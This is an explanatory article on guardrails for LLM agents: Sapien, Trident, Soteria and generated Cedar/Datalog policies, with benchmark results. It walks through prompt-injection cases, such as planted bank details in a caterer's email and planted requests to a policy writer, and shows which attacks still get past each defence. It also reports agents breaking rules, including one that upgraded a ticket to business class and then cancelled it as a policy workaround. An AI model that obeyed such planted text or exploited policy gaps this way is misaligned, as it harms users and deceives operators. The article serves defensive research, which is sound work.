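Other requirements need judgement. If the user asks for a summary of notes.md, a predicate can use a language model to check whether the draft email faithfully summarises the file. The model receives only the two texts and a yes-or-no question. This check can only tighten the policy, because the call must also pass every other condition. If planted text causes the model to give the wrong answer, the email may have the wrong content, but the agent can still send only one email, and only to Alice.

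### Paying the Acme invoice

For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", a policy could look like this, with simplified names:

`list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(is_owed))`

Suppose the saved list contains an $840 invoice from Acme and a $300 invoice from another supplier, Birch. The function is_owed looks up Acme's invoice in the list and returns true if the proposed amount matches.

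| Step | Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay Acme $840 | Refuse | The agent has not read the invoice list |
| 2 | List the invoices | Allow | The policy starts with this call |
| 3 | Pay Birch $300 | Refuse | The vendor must be Acme |
| 4 | Pay Acme $8,400 | Refuse | Acme's invoice is for $840 |
| 5 | Pay Acme $840 | Allow | The order, vendor and amount are all right |
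| 6 | Pay Acme $840 again | Refuse | The policy contains only one payment |

Tiffany and colleagues list the refusals for wrong order, wrong vendor and invented amount. The refusal in step 6 follows from the policy language, because the pattern has no repetition sign after the payment. A policy that only listed permitted tools would allow all six calls.

The policy does not check that the invoice is genuine. Although an attacker cannot change the payment test, they may be able to change the data it uses. If they could add a false Acme invoice to the list, is_owed would accept the false amount.

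### Keeping track of several readings

Sapien converts each policy into an automaton and tracks the agent's progress through it, but a call sometimes fits the policy in more than one place. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and reply to a question from Bob, in either order. Both tasks start with an inbox search, and the policy does not fix the search words because either "Acme" or "invoice" might find the right message. Sapien therefore cannot determine which task the agent's first search belongs to.

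It keeps both possibilities open. Each one, called a configuration, combines a position in the automaton with the results saved so far.

| Call | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" | These are the invoice results | These are the results for Bob's question |
| Search for "Acme" | These are the results for Bob's question | These are the invoice results |
| Forward message 9 | Ruled out, because the supposed invoice results contain no Acme invoice | Allowed, because message 9 is an Acme invoice in the invoice results |
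| Reply to message 7 | – | Allowed, because message 7 is in the results for Bob's question |

Sapien blocks a call only if no remaining reading permits it. A program that chose reading A after the first search would have blocked forwarding the invoice. Keeping both readings does not loosen the policy, because each has its own saved results, and a call's permission and evidence must come from the same reading.

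### What a hijacked agent could still do

An ordinary test with planted text measures the policy and the agent's own resistance together. To separate them, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controls the agent and can make it propose any call. They then asked whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every narrow model check returns yes, and that any part of the policy left open and filled in from attacker-controlled text allows everything.

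For each attack, software first checked whether the policy forbade a tool the attack needed. If it didn't, the software replayed a known attack where one existed, and another model searched for a permitted route to the goal. People judged the remaining cases.

The first set of attacks came from AgentDojo. The second used Toolathlon, a benchmark with 32 applications, more than 600 tools and 108 tasks that often take dozens of steps. Toolathlon has no attackers, so the researchers wrote 212 attack goals, such as changing a rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. These attacks misuse tools that the task needs. For comparison, a model also wrote a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

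| Attacks | Blocked by the tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon sample, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The tool list does well on AgentDojo because most of those attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. Toolathlon is harder, and over a third of its attacks still get past Sapien with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of Sapien's memory of earlier calls. The tool list puts no limits on arguments, while Conseca and Progent do, so part of the gap between Sapien and the tool list may come simply from checking arguments.

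For every agent in the comparison, the researchers also switched off a Toolathlon tool that runs arbitrary Python. Writing a policy for each task therefore does not solve the problem LeanGuard had with shell commands.

Attacks that depend on meaning make up 82% of the remaining successes on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. Usually the harm is in the content of a permitted message or file. In the other cases, the user told the agent to follow text that the attacker controls. One AgentDojo goal, which only requires the agent to output a certain sentence, accounts for 36% of all successful attacks on that benchmark. Sapien never checks it because it involves no tool call.

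Imprecise policies explain another 16% of the successes on Toolathlon but only 2% on AgentDojo. Often the policy limited the agent to a folder when it could have named the file. In one AgentDojo case, the policy writer got a parameter's name wrong and left the real parameter unrestricted. The other 16% on AgentDojo come from unrestricted access to reading tools, for example when the attacker wants the agent to open a particular web page. Stricter reading rules would stop this, but they would also hinder an agent that has to gather information before it can act.

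Sapien had little effect on task success. On AgentDojo, agents completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a guardrail, depending on the model. With the tool list, they completed up to two fewer. On the full Toolathlon suite, the success rate with Sapien was within 4% of the unguarded agent's. On a sample of 20 tasks with four models, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

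The failures usually came from wrong guesses about data the policy writer had not seen. In one case, the policy required the name in the user's request, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury". The tool list did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon, partly because its writer had to either allow or block a tool such as email entirely, and often blocked it. But Sapien's policies take longer to write, which slows the agent down.

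### Three models with separate inputs

Sapien restricts only the calls that the agent's model makes, and the model still reads everything. *Trident* (November 2026) also restricts what the model can learn. In its main example, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email that the user's manager has forwarded. The email contains an invoice and a few other requests, and the user wants the bill paid from the team account. An attacker has added a line saying that the caterer's bank details have changed. The agent cannot ignore the email, because the email determines what it has to do.

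Trident divides the work between three language models.

| Model | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request, trusted records, and short answers about untrusted text | Proposes tool calls |
| Data model | Untrusted text, such as the email | Answers the planner's questions, and has no tools |
| Policy model | The user's request, the administrator's policy and the tool definitions | Writes the task's policy before anything reads the email |

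A reference monitor checks every output of all three. When the planner needs a longer piece of untrusted text, such as a drafted reply, it gets a sealed handle. It can pass the handle to a tool but cannot read the text.

Permissions have three layers. The administrator writes a root policy for all tasks, which might allow payments of up to $5,000 to any vendor on file. The policy model then writes a ceiling for this task, which allows one payment and emails to Jane and one vendor contact. The third layer, the task policy, sets what the agent may do at the moment. At first it allows no payment, because nobody has established who the caterer is. An ordinary call has to pass all three layers. The user can approve a call that exceeds the ceiling, but not one that exceeds the root policy.

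The payment rule comes from a template that the administrator wrote in advance, which permits one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ if θ comes from a vendor record on file. The policy model can select or narrow this template but cannot widen it. When the agent looks up the caterer in the company's records, the monitor replaces θ with the account in the record. The monitor rejects the account number in the attacker's line because that number comes from the email.

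The amount is less protected because no trusted record shows what the caterer is owed. The amount comes from the invoice in the email, and only the cap limits it. An attacker who could edit the invoice could raise an $840 bill to $5,000, but the money would still go to the real caterer.

### A budget for untrusted information

The planner has to learn something from the email, so Trident measures how much. The data model must choose its answer from a fixed set, and the monitor counts log₂ n bits for a question with n possible answers. "Does the email contain an invoice?" uses 1 bit, and "Which of the three vendors on file sent it?" uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The monitor deducts these bits from an influence budget, β. A separate feedback budget, σ, covers replies that tell the planner whether a query or call succeeded. Each of these replies uses 1 bit if hidden information might affect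 it.

From these budgets, Trident's designers derive a limit on how many different courses an attacker can make the agent take:

number of observable traces ≤ 2^(β+σ)

An observable trace is the sequence of the planner's proposals, the replies it receives and the calls that run, excluding the contents of sealed handles. If the budgets are β = 6 for answers and σ = 2 for success-or-failure replies, the answers can take at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations and the replies at most 2² = 4, so there are at most 64 × 4 = 256 traces. As long as the trusted inputs, the user's approvals and the models' random choices stay the same, the agent will follow one of those 256 traces whatever text an attacker tries. If both budgets are zero, the text cannot change the trace. The proof is machine-checked in Lean.

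The limit applies to the total number of possible traces, harmful or not. If the policy allows a harmful action, a single yes-or-no answer may be enough to trigger it. Real work also requires budgets much larger than 8 bits. In Trident's tests, the median run on tasks that depend on untrusted text used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even budgets of 19 and 5 bits allow about 17 million traces.

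The designers set the budgets too high to run out in these tests, so the results come from the sealed handles, the policies and user approval. When they replayed the GPT-4.1 runs with each budget capped at 32 bits, attack success fell only from 4.1% to 3.1%, and task completion fell from 54.2% to 49.0%. The budget is currently more useful as a guarantee for simple tasks than as a practical defence for complicated ones.

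### Results when untrusted text decides the plan

Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to base its plan on what it reads. Trident therefore introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In 43 of them, the request leaves part of the plan to be determined by a text the agent has to read, and that text also contains the attack.

They compared Trident with Progent, with the information-flow system FIDES and with CaMeL, in which a model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any data. For systems that ask for approval, they considered two kinds of user. One approves everything. The other rejects any request that names the attacker's target, such as the attacker's bank account. Real users would fall somewhere in between. These are the ReplanInject results with GPT-4.1:

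| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded, user approves everything | Attacks that succeeded, careful user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% | No approval step |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% | No approval step |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% | No approval step |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 11.9% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0% |

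CaMeL and FIDES without approvals are secure here mainly because they can complete so little of the work. Progent's result shows the danger of letting the policy writer read tool results. Some planted texts contained requests for the policy writer to permit the attacker's call, and a third of all attacks succeeded when every update was approved. The 1.0% attack success rate that Shi and colleagues measured on AgentDojo under the same approval setting is therefore a poor guide to tasks like these.

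With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more of the attacked tasks than Trident, 75.2% compared with 64.4%. But FIDES asked for approval more often, 1.46 times per run compared with Trident's 1.18. When the user approved everything, FIDES let through 6.0% of attacks and Trident 3.4%. FIDES also allowed its planner to read untrusted text in 90% of runs, and after that only the user could block a harmful call.

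On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Trident and Progent each completed 64.0% of the attacked tasks. CaMeL completed 46.4%, while FIDES completed 46.0% with approvals and 26.8% without. If the user approved everything, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Trident, 3.1% against FIDES with approvals and 4.6% against Progent. With a careful user, the rates were 0%, 0.7% and 1.4%, respectively.

On ReplanInject, Trident's designers replaced its hand-written root policies with generic ones that allowed all reading and left all writing to the generated policy or the user. GPT-4.1 still completed 52.5% of the attacked tasks, and attack success rose only from 4.1% to 5.8% when the user approved everything. This is good evidence that a policy generated for the task can provide much of the protection without carefully hand-written root policies, at least when a second model reads the untrusted text.

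### One model constraining another

Critics object that the approach is circular, since it seems odd to have a language model write the guardrail's rules if language models are too unreliable to act without a guardrail. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Conseca, because its planner and policy writer are both language models and its design assumes that the policy writer is safe.

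Tiffany and colleagues answer that the agent and the policy writer work under different conditions. The agent reads untrusted text and acts over many steps, so it can be hijacked or drift from its goal. The policy writer sees only the request and the tool documentation, and does one well-defined job. An attacker who can only plant text in emails and web pages therefore cannot reach it.

Isolating the policy writer from untrusted input is a good defense against prompt injection, provided that the trusted input is trustworthy. Conseca's prototype trusted email addresses and file names, and Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an address can be long enough to hold instructions. Sapien and Trident both trust the descriptions of their tools. In DTap, the attack suite used to test LeanGuard, some attackers plant instructions in the tools themselves, and a policy writer that read a description containing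 them would no longer be isolated.

The answer helps less with ordinary mistakes. In the tests of Sapien and Trident, the same language model both wrote the policy and ran the agent. If the model misunderstands a request the same way both times, the policy will allow the agent's wrong action. Using two different models might make shared mistakes rarer, but neither team tried this.

Vague requests can lead to policies that allow too much, even when the policy writer makes no mistake. "Handle my inbox" could justify almost any action on an email account. If the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, Sapien's policy for "reply to Bob" allows a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker who chose the name to get a reply. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version of Sapien could notice the ambiguity and ask the user before writing the policy.

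The answer fails completely when the user tells the agent to follow someone else's text, as in "do what this email says". Tiffany and colleagues argue that such a user has in effect made the text part of the request. That is reasonable for a to-do list that only the user can edit. But anyone can send an email, and once the policy writer works from the email, an attacker can reach the policy writer through it. In their own security test, Tiffany and colleagues count these cases as successful attacks.

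Trident never shows the email to its policy model, and it asks the user to approve calls that the policy does not cover. The user then has to spot the attacker's request among the legitimate ones. On ReplanInject's three fully delegated tasks, attacks succeeded in 13.9% to 27.8% of runs, depending on the model, when the user approved everything. No policy can reliably separate the attacker's request from the legitimate ones, because the user never said what the email was supposed to ask for.

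For such requests, the most dependable limits are those a person wrote beforehand. In the caterer example, Trident's root policy blocks a payment to an account that is not on file, even if the user approves it. Progent also lets an organisation set fixed prohibitions that no generated policy can override. A company can therefore let a model write a new policy for each task while reviewed rules limit the damage a bad policy can do.

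## The case for verifying the whole plan before acting

Suppose an airline customer wants to replace her flight and pay for the new one with two travel certificates. The agent cancels the old booking, which the rules allow. It then tries to book the new flight, but the guardrail blocks the call because the airline accepts only one certificate per booking. Both decisions are correct, but the customer now has no flight, and her old seat may be gone.

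Supporters of plan verification conclude that the agent should write a plan and a prover should check it before the agent calls any tool. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Erik Meijer called this approach "generate, verify, then execute" and compared it to the way Java checks a program's compiled code before running it, so that nobody has to trust the program's author. He and colleagues, at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, built a full version, Soteria, and published it in November 2026.

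### Contracts, rules and sub-plans

Soteria relies on tool contracts and policy specifications. A tool contract gives the precondition and postcondition of a single call. For example, the contract for a payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy specification covers the whole sequence of calls, such as the rule that an airline agent must check for flown flights before it cancels a reservation.

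Specifications can also track where data came from. This one requires a refund to be based on an earlier lookup of the same reservation:

∀ c : Refund . ∃ c′ : GetReservation . c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation

The arrow ⇝ means "contributed to". The rule stops an agent from refunding an amount it made up, but not from refunding twice the fare, because that amount still depends on the fare. He et al. give this rule only as an illustration, and none of the 98 rules in their experiments uses the arrow.

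A single plan for a complicated request is hard to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures. It verifies each sub-plan separately, gives it a contract and then treats it like a tool. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the planner only has to connect the cancellation and refund sub-plans. In airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan size from 11 states to 8, and 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans.

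### A cancellation plan with a missing check

A Soteria plan consists of states joined by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and can have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that determines whether the agent may take that transition.

He et al. give the following plan for cancelling a reservation. Their simplified policy allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only if the customer has not flown any part of the trip.

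| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Compute the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Cancel if 24 hours or less, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan never checks for flown flights.

To find the mistake, Soteria translates the plan into the language of the Dafny verifier and adds a log for each kind of call that a rule mentions. The logs exist only inside the proof. Each entry holds a call's step number, arguments and result. The rule about flown flights then becomes a statement about two logs. For every i with 0 ≤ i < |Cancel|, there must be a j with 0 ≤ j < |CheckNotFlown| such that:

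- CheckNotFlown[j].step < Cancel[i].step
- CheckNotFlown[j].reservation = Cancel[i].reservation
- CheckNotFlown[j].result = true

|Cancel| is the number of entries in the cancellation log. Dafny tries to prove the statement at every final state, for every path and every tool result that the contracts permit. On the path to Done, the cancellation log has one entry and the other log has none. No j satisfies 0 ≤ j < 0, so the proof fails. Soteria then sends the planner an error that identifies the broken rule.

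The planner repairs the plan by adding a state between Look up and Check age that checks for flown flights. The plan also needs a guard that sends a false result to Not permitted. Without it, the plan could continue to Cancel after the check returned false. The log would then have an entry for the check, but not one with the result "true", and the proof would fail again. In the main experiments, the planner had eight retries to produce a plan that passed.

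### What the three proofs cover

Dafny also proves that every call meets its tool's contract and that the plan cannot get stuck. For each state, Soteria builds a formula K that describes everything the plan can rely on at that point, based on earlier guards and postconditions. If a call has guard g and precondition P, the contract proof must show that

K ∧ g ⇒ P

If the transitions out of a state have guards g₁ to gₙ, the agent can always continue when

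K ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

In the cancellation plan, "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", the agent would have no transition to take for a booking exactly 24 hours old, and Soteria would reject the plan. The third proof repeats the proof about the logs for every rule.

The proofs depend on how well people describe the tools and goals. In one of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model's plan deletes every text file. If the goal requires only that those two files be gone, the plan passes. The verifier rejects the plan only if the goal also requires that all other files remain.

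A plan that cannot get stuck may still leave the customer's task unfinished. Soteria's plans can end in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the agent cannot safely continue. Either ending satisfies the progress proof. A plan that let the agent cancel the old flight, discover the two certificates and then halt would pass all three proofs, unless someone had written a rule or postcondition to exclude that outcome.

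*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) adds a stronger condition to a step-by-step check. Its supervisor uses a model of the states the agent can reach to refuse any call after which the agent could no longer finish safely, and it refuses only the calls it must to guarantee this. If the model included the certificate limit and the customer had no other way to pay, the supervisor would refuse the call to cancel the old flight. A guardrail can therefore look ahead without a verified plan, but it needs a model of what the agent might do.

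### Why a monitor still runs

An agent can still deviate from a verified plan. In tests by He and colleagues, agents given verified plans but no monitor broke a rule in 20% of airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 42% with Gemini 3 Flash. Some plans also never pass every proof. If the planner runs out of attempts, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and adds warnings about the unproven rules to the agent's prompt.

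For both reasons, a monitor checks each call against the contracts and rules before the call runs. The monitor can compare actual values, so it does not need a prover. It also checks the tool's result against the postcondition. If the tool has broken its contract, Soteria stops the task, because the proofs depend on the contract being accurate.

The verified plan helps the agent recover from a block. Soteria presents the plan as a worklist, a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. If the booking is 26 hours old, the cancellation branch disappears. If the agent tries to cancel before checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and identifies the missing check, while the worklist still shows the remaining steps. When the worklist has no alternative, the agent has to work out what to do on its own.

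The agent may depart from the worklist as long as the monitor approves. For example, if the customer also asks about a second reservation, the agent can look it up even though the plan doesn't include that step. A stricter mode for high-stakes work allows only the calls in a fully verified plan, so it would refuse the lookup.

The plan is especially useful for rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. The proof shows that every path through the plan includes the later read. But if the agent leaves the plan and skips the read, the monitor, like Agent-C, can detect this only when the task ends.

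### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 Toolathlon tasks that involve files, documents and a terminal. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three guardrails: NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to judge each call, and AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which check calls against rules.

A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. τ²-bench's own scoring is more lenient. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 retail runs in which the agent accessed product information before authenticating the customer, and 13 of them received full marks.

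With Soteria, the agents broke no rules in any task. No alternative kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations on any benchmark. The table shows the best alternative's success rate, followed by Soteria's.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
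| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. As with Agent-C, they are more informative than the perfect compliance.

The largest gain was for Opus on retail tasks. Without a guardrail, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It called the tool for the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. Soteria's plan specified which change to make and when, so the gain had little to do with avoiding dead ends.

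Much of Soteria's advantage on retail tasks might disappear if the agent reasoned for longer. He and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort, and the unguarded Opus completed 53.5% of retail tasks, counting runs that broke rules. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 91.9% at maximum effort, slightly more than Opus achieved with Soteria. Anthropic's figure is not directly comparable with the Soteria result, because Anthropic did not exclude runs that broke He and colleagues' rules.

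On Toolathlon, Soteria leads only if completions that broke a rule do not count. The unguarded Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks but broke a rule in 8 of those, leaving 5 that count as successes. With Soteria, it completed 8 tasks in total. Haiku's completions fell from 7 to 4. Many of the Toolathlon rules describe good working habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it, and breaking one may cause no harm. An operator who cared mainly about finished work might prefer the unguarded agent.

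### How much the plan contributes

On the airline tasks, He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time.

| Setup | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | No violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, Gemini 3 Flash | No violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| With verification | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
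| With the monitor as well | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

Verification alone added one successful task out of 50 with GPT-5.4-mini and none with Gemini. The monitor added far more, but He and colleagues did not test it without a plan, so the results do not show how much the plan adds to the monitor.

AgentSpec is the closest comparison because He and colleagues translated their rules into its format. It reached 50% with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini, but it let some violations through, so it was not equivalent to Soteria's monitor. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini, limited to three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. These results support combining a plan with a monitor but give little evidence that proving the plan correct improves task success.

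### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Critics object that for some tasks, such as handling the caterer's email in *Trident*, the agent cannot know the steps until it has read outside data. Dantas and colleagues argue that realistic agents mostly plan in response to what they find, and that static analysis cannot verify such plans.

*AgentDyn* tested defences on 60 tasks that all require the agent to revise its plan, for example because a checkout page requires a login first. CaMeL, which uses a fixed program, completed none of them with any of the four models tested. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can adjust it during the task, completed 30–37% with three commercial models. The same models completed 52–60% without a defence.

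*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou and Eckhoff, 2026) adds a model checker to CaMeL. The checker searches a plan's possible runs for one that breaks a temporal rule. If it finds one, it returns that run so that the agent can repair the plan. This can stop an unsafe plan before any tool call, but even a better verifier could not supply steps that nobody could have known in advance.

Soteria is more flexible than CaMeL. Its plans can include branches for different results, such as finding that a flight has already been flown. A plan can also let a language model make a narrow choice, such as which flights to pick from search results, and require that those flights have enough seats for every passenger. In conversations, Soteria writes a new plan at each turn. The agent may also leave the worklist, so an unforeseen step does not have to end the task.

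But the proof does not cover unforeseen steps. If the caterer's email requires a payment that is not in the plan, only the monitor checks it, one call at a time. Making a new plan at each turn doesn't remove the original problem either, because the customer might mention her two certificates only after the agent has followed a verified plan and cancelled her flight. Soteria also rejects plans with loops, so a plan cannot include searching repeatedly until a seat becomes available.

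He and colleagues did not test Soteria on AgentDyn's tasks. On Toolathlon, the agent completed fewer tasks with the two Claude models. That is consistent with the objection, since the agent worked from a single plan, but the monitor's blocks could also explain the drop. Verifying plans seems best suited to procedures that an organisation has already written down, such as returns and cancellations.

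### The work of writing the rules

Each benchmark's specifications took a few hours of human work, mostly reading the policy and checking a model's draft. This produced 24 rules for airline tasks, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A company without a similar set of test tasks might discover such errors and gaps only after deployment.

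The published rules still contain gaps. The airline policy offers $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in both cases. An agent could therefore give a family of four $400 for a delay that entitles them to $200, and Soteria would count this as compliant.

Another rule allows customers to cancel business-class tickets. In one unguarded run, an agent upgraded a ticket to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but any earlier lookup that shows business class satisfies their formula. A plan that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again, checked for flown flights and then cancelled would therefore satisfy both cancellation rules.

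The policy is unclear about some sequences of this kind. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that the policy does not settle whether a customer may upgrade a basic economy ticket in order to change its flights. Gaps and ambiguities in the policy affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. The airline would have to settle these cases before anyone could write a correct rule for the prover.

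## Whether generated constraints match the policy they come from

A proof about a constraint is worth only as much as the translation that produced the constraint. Suppose a model turns "transfers to one recipient must not exceed $500 a day" into this Datalog rule:

Deny(a) ← Transfer(a, recipient, amount), PaidToday(recipient, total), total > 500

The rule parses, its types match, and it allows some transfers and blocks others. But it compares the cap only with what the recipient has already received, leaving out the transfer the agent proposes. If Dana has received $250 today, the rule allows another $300 or $30,000. The last condition should be `total + amount > 500`.

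Palumbo and colleagues say a translation must have both coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the policy has at least one rule. Faithfulness means that the requirement behind each rule justifies that rule. The faulty cap rule covers the cap but is not faithful to it. Software can do much of the coverage check by numbering the requirements and looking for a rule that cites each number. Faithfulness is harder to check because it involves comparing a rule with a requirement written in prose.

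### How much of a policy a program can check

Some policies are too vague to translate into constraints. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% give the agent no safety or security requirements. Another 24% give only broad goals, such as telling the agent to refuse unsafe requests without defining "unsafe".

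They then sorted the requirements in three more precise policies. One came from τ²-bench and one from CAR-bench, which tests in-car voice assistants. The third was for MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with medical records. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so the researchers generated one with 88 rules, 50 from GPT-5.2 and 38 from an automated hazard analysis. They set aside the 31 that only gave information, applied to the wider system or did not fit the available tools.

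| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |

Overall, a program can enforce 74% of the requirements. All but five of those need only simple checks, the most common of which compares a call's arguments with stored records.

The τ²-bench share looks high compared with the count by Kang and colleagues, who found that a call's arguments alone are enough to check only 14 of 43 airline requirements. The counts differ mainly because, in Hong and colleagues' setup, the program can look up records and a fixed confirmation step replaces a conversation about consent.

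The requirements that a program cannot enforce concern things like tone, invented information and common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. An engineer could write a program that blocks compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but a customer who asks for "some money back" would then get nothing. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether this substitute rule is acceptable.

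### A pipeline that writes Cedar rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, so *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses an automated pipeline to generate them from the same 88-rule medical policy. The generated rules are in Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language in which each rule permits or forbids a type of request.

1. A program derives a schema from the tool definitions. The schema lists the actions and fields that a rule may mention.
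2. A generator, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy, and drafts the rules.
3. A deterministic critic checks the syntax and the schema, and looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. The generator gets up to three retries to fix any errors.
4. A model critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the draft against a rubric that includes whether the rules match the original text.

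Cedar evaluates rules without a model at run time. But a Cedar version of the faulty cap rule would pass the deterministic critic, so only the model critic could catch the mistake. ShieldAgent also uses a model to check whether its rules match the policy when it refines them.

Mondl and colleagues report that their rules cover more of the policy than the ones Hong and colleagues wrote by hand, which they count as 23 of 88. The current version of Hong and colleagues' study gives 34 as the number of hand-coded medical rules and 23 as the number judged unenforceable. Mondl and colleagues cite the study under an earlier title, so the count may have changed between versions. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe extra rules from Hong and colleagues' code, so some Cedar rules in the test did not come from the policy text.

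### Blocking every write

The evidence for wider coverage is how often the rules blocked something. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through Cedar. Some runs came from ordinary clinical tasks, and others came from prompts designed to make the agent break the policy. The agents had used raw web requests, typed tools, or typed tools with the hand-written guardrails. The last column below shows what a ban on all writes would have blocked.

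| Tasks | Agent's setup | Runs that attempted a write | Blocked by the Cedar rules | Blocked by a ban on writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw requests | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 84 | 79 | 84 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools, guardrails | 86 | 85 | 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw requests | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools, guardrails | 32 | 32 | 32 |

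Banning all writes would match or beat the generated rules in every row, so these figures cannot show that the rules match the policy. With raw requests, the rules blocked all 89 ordinary runs that tried to change a record, including any that complied with the policy.

The two rules that blocked the most calls suggest how this could happen. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write, and the other requires confirmation. Each fired 416 times. Cedar stores nothing between requests, so it can check for a confirmation only if the surrounding software includes it in the request. If the replayed runs contained no confirmations, perhaps because the agent had nobody to ask, the confirmation rule would block every write, however careful the agent was.

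The generated rules may also miss violations. With raw requests, Cedar's block rate was lower than the rate of unsafe runs under the hand-written rules, at 30.3% compared with 39.0% on ordinary tasks and 72.0% compared with 78.0% on adversarial ones, although Mondl and colleagues write that it was consistently higher. If both studies scored the same runs, at least 26 ordinary runs broke a hand-written rule and were not blocked by Cedar.

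Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage, not the agent's usefulness, and warn that developers may switch off a policy that is too strict. Testing whether the constraints match the policy would require labelled examples of both permitted and forbidden writes.

### Translating a rule back into prose

Palumbo and colleagues add checks for faithfulness when they translate the airline policy into Datalog. A model splits the policy into numbered requirements, and every rule must cite one. A back-translator then describes a rule in ordinary language without seeing the requirement it came from, and only afterward compares the description with that requirement. Hiding the requirement matters because a model that had just read "must not exceed $500 a day" might describe the faulty cap rule in those words.

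The last check uses recordings of the agent running without enforcement. A model judge reads the original policy and the conversation, then labels each proposed call as compliant or not. The pipeline revises the rules until they match every label except those found to be wrong.

Palumbo and colleagues ran this process five times and tested each resulting policy on three new tasks, with five attempts at each. All five policies had agreed with the judge. Two of them let the agent succeed in all 15 attempts, as the hand-written policy did, but the worst allowed only 10 successes. Five translations from an earlier version of the pipeline had an average success rate of 85%, and the worst had a rate of 53%. Across both versions, only three of the ten policies let the agent succeed in every attempt.

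Seven of the eight failures in the main test were blocked cancellations on a single task. In simplified form, the airline allows a cancellation if

business class ∨ booked within 24 hours ∨ cancelled by the airline ∨ (insured ∧ covered reason)

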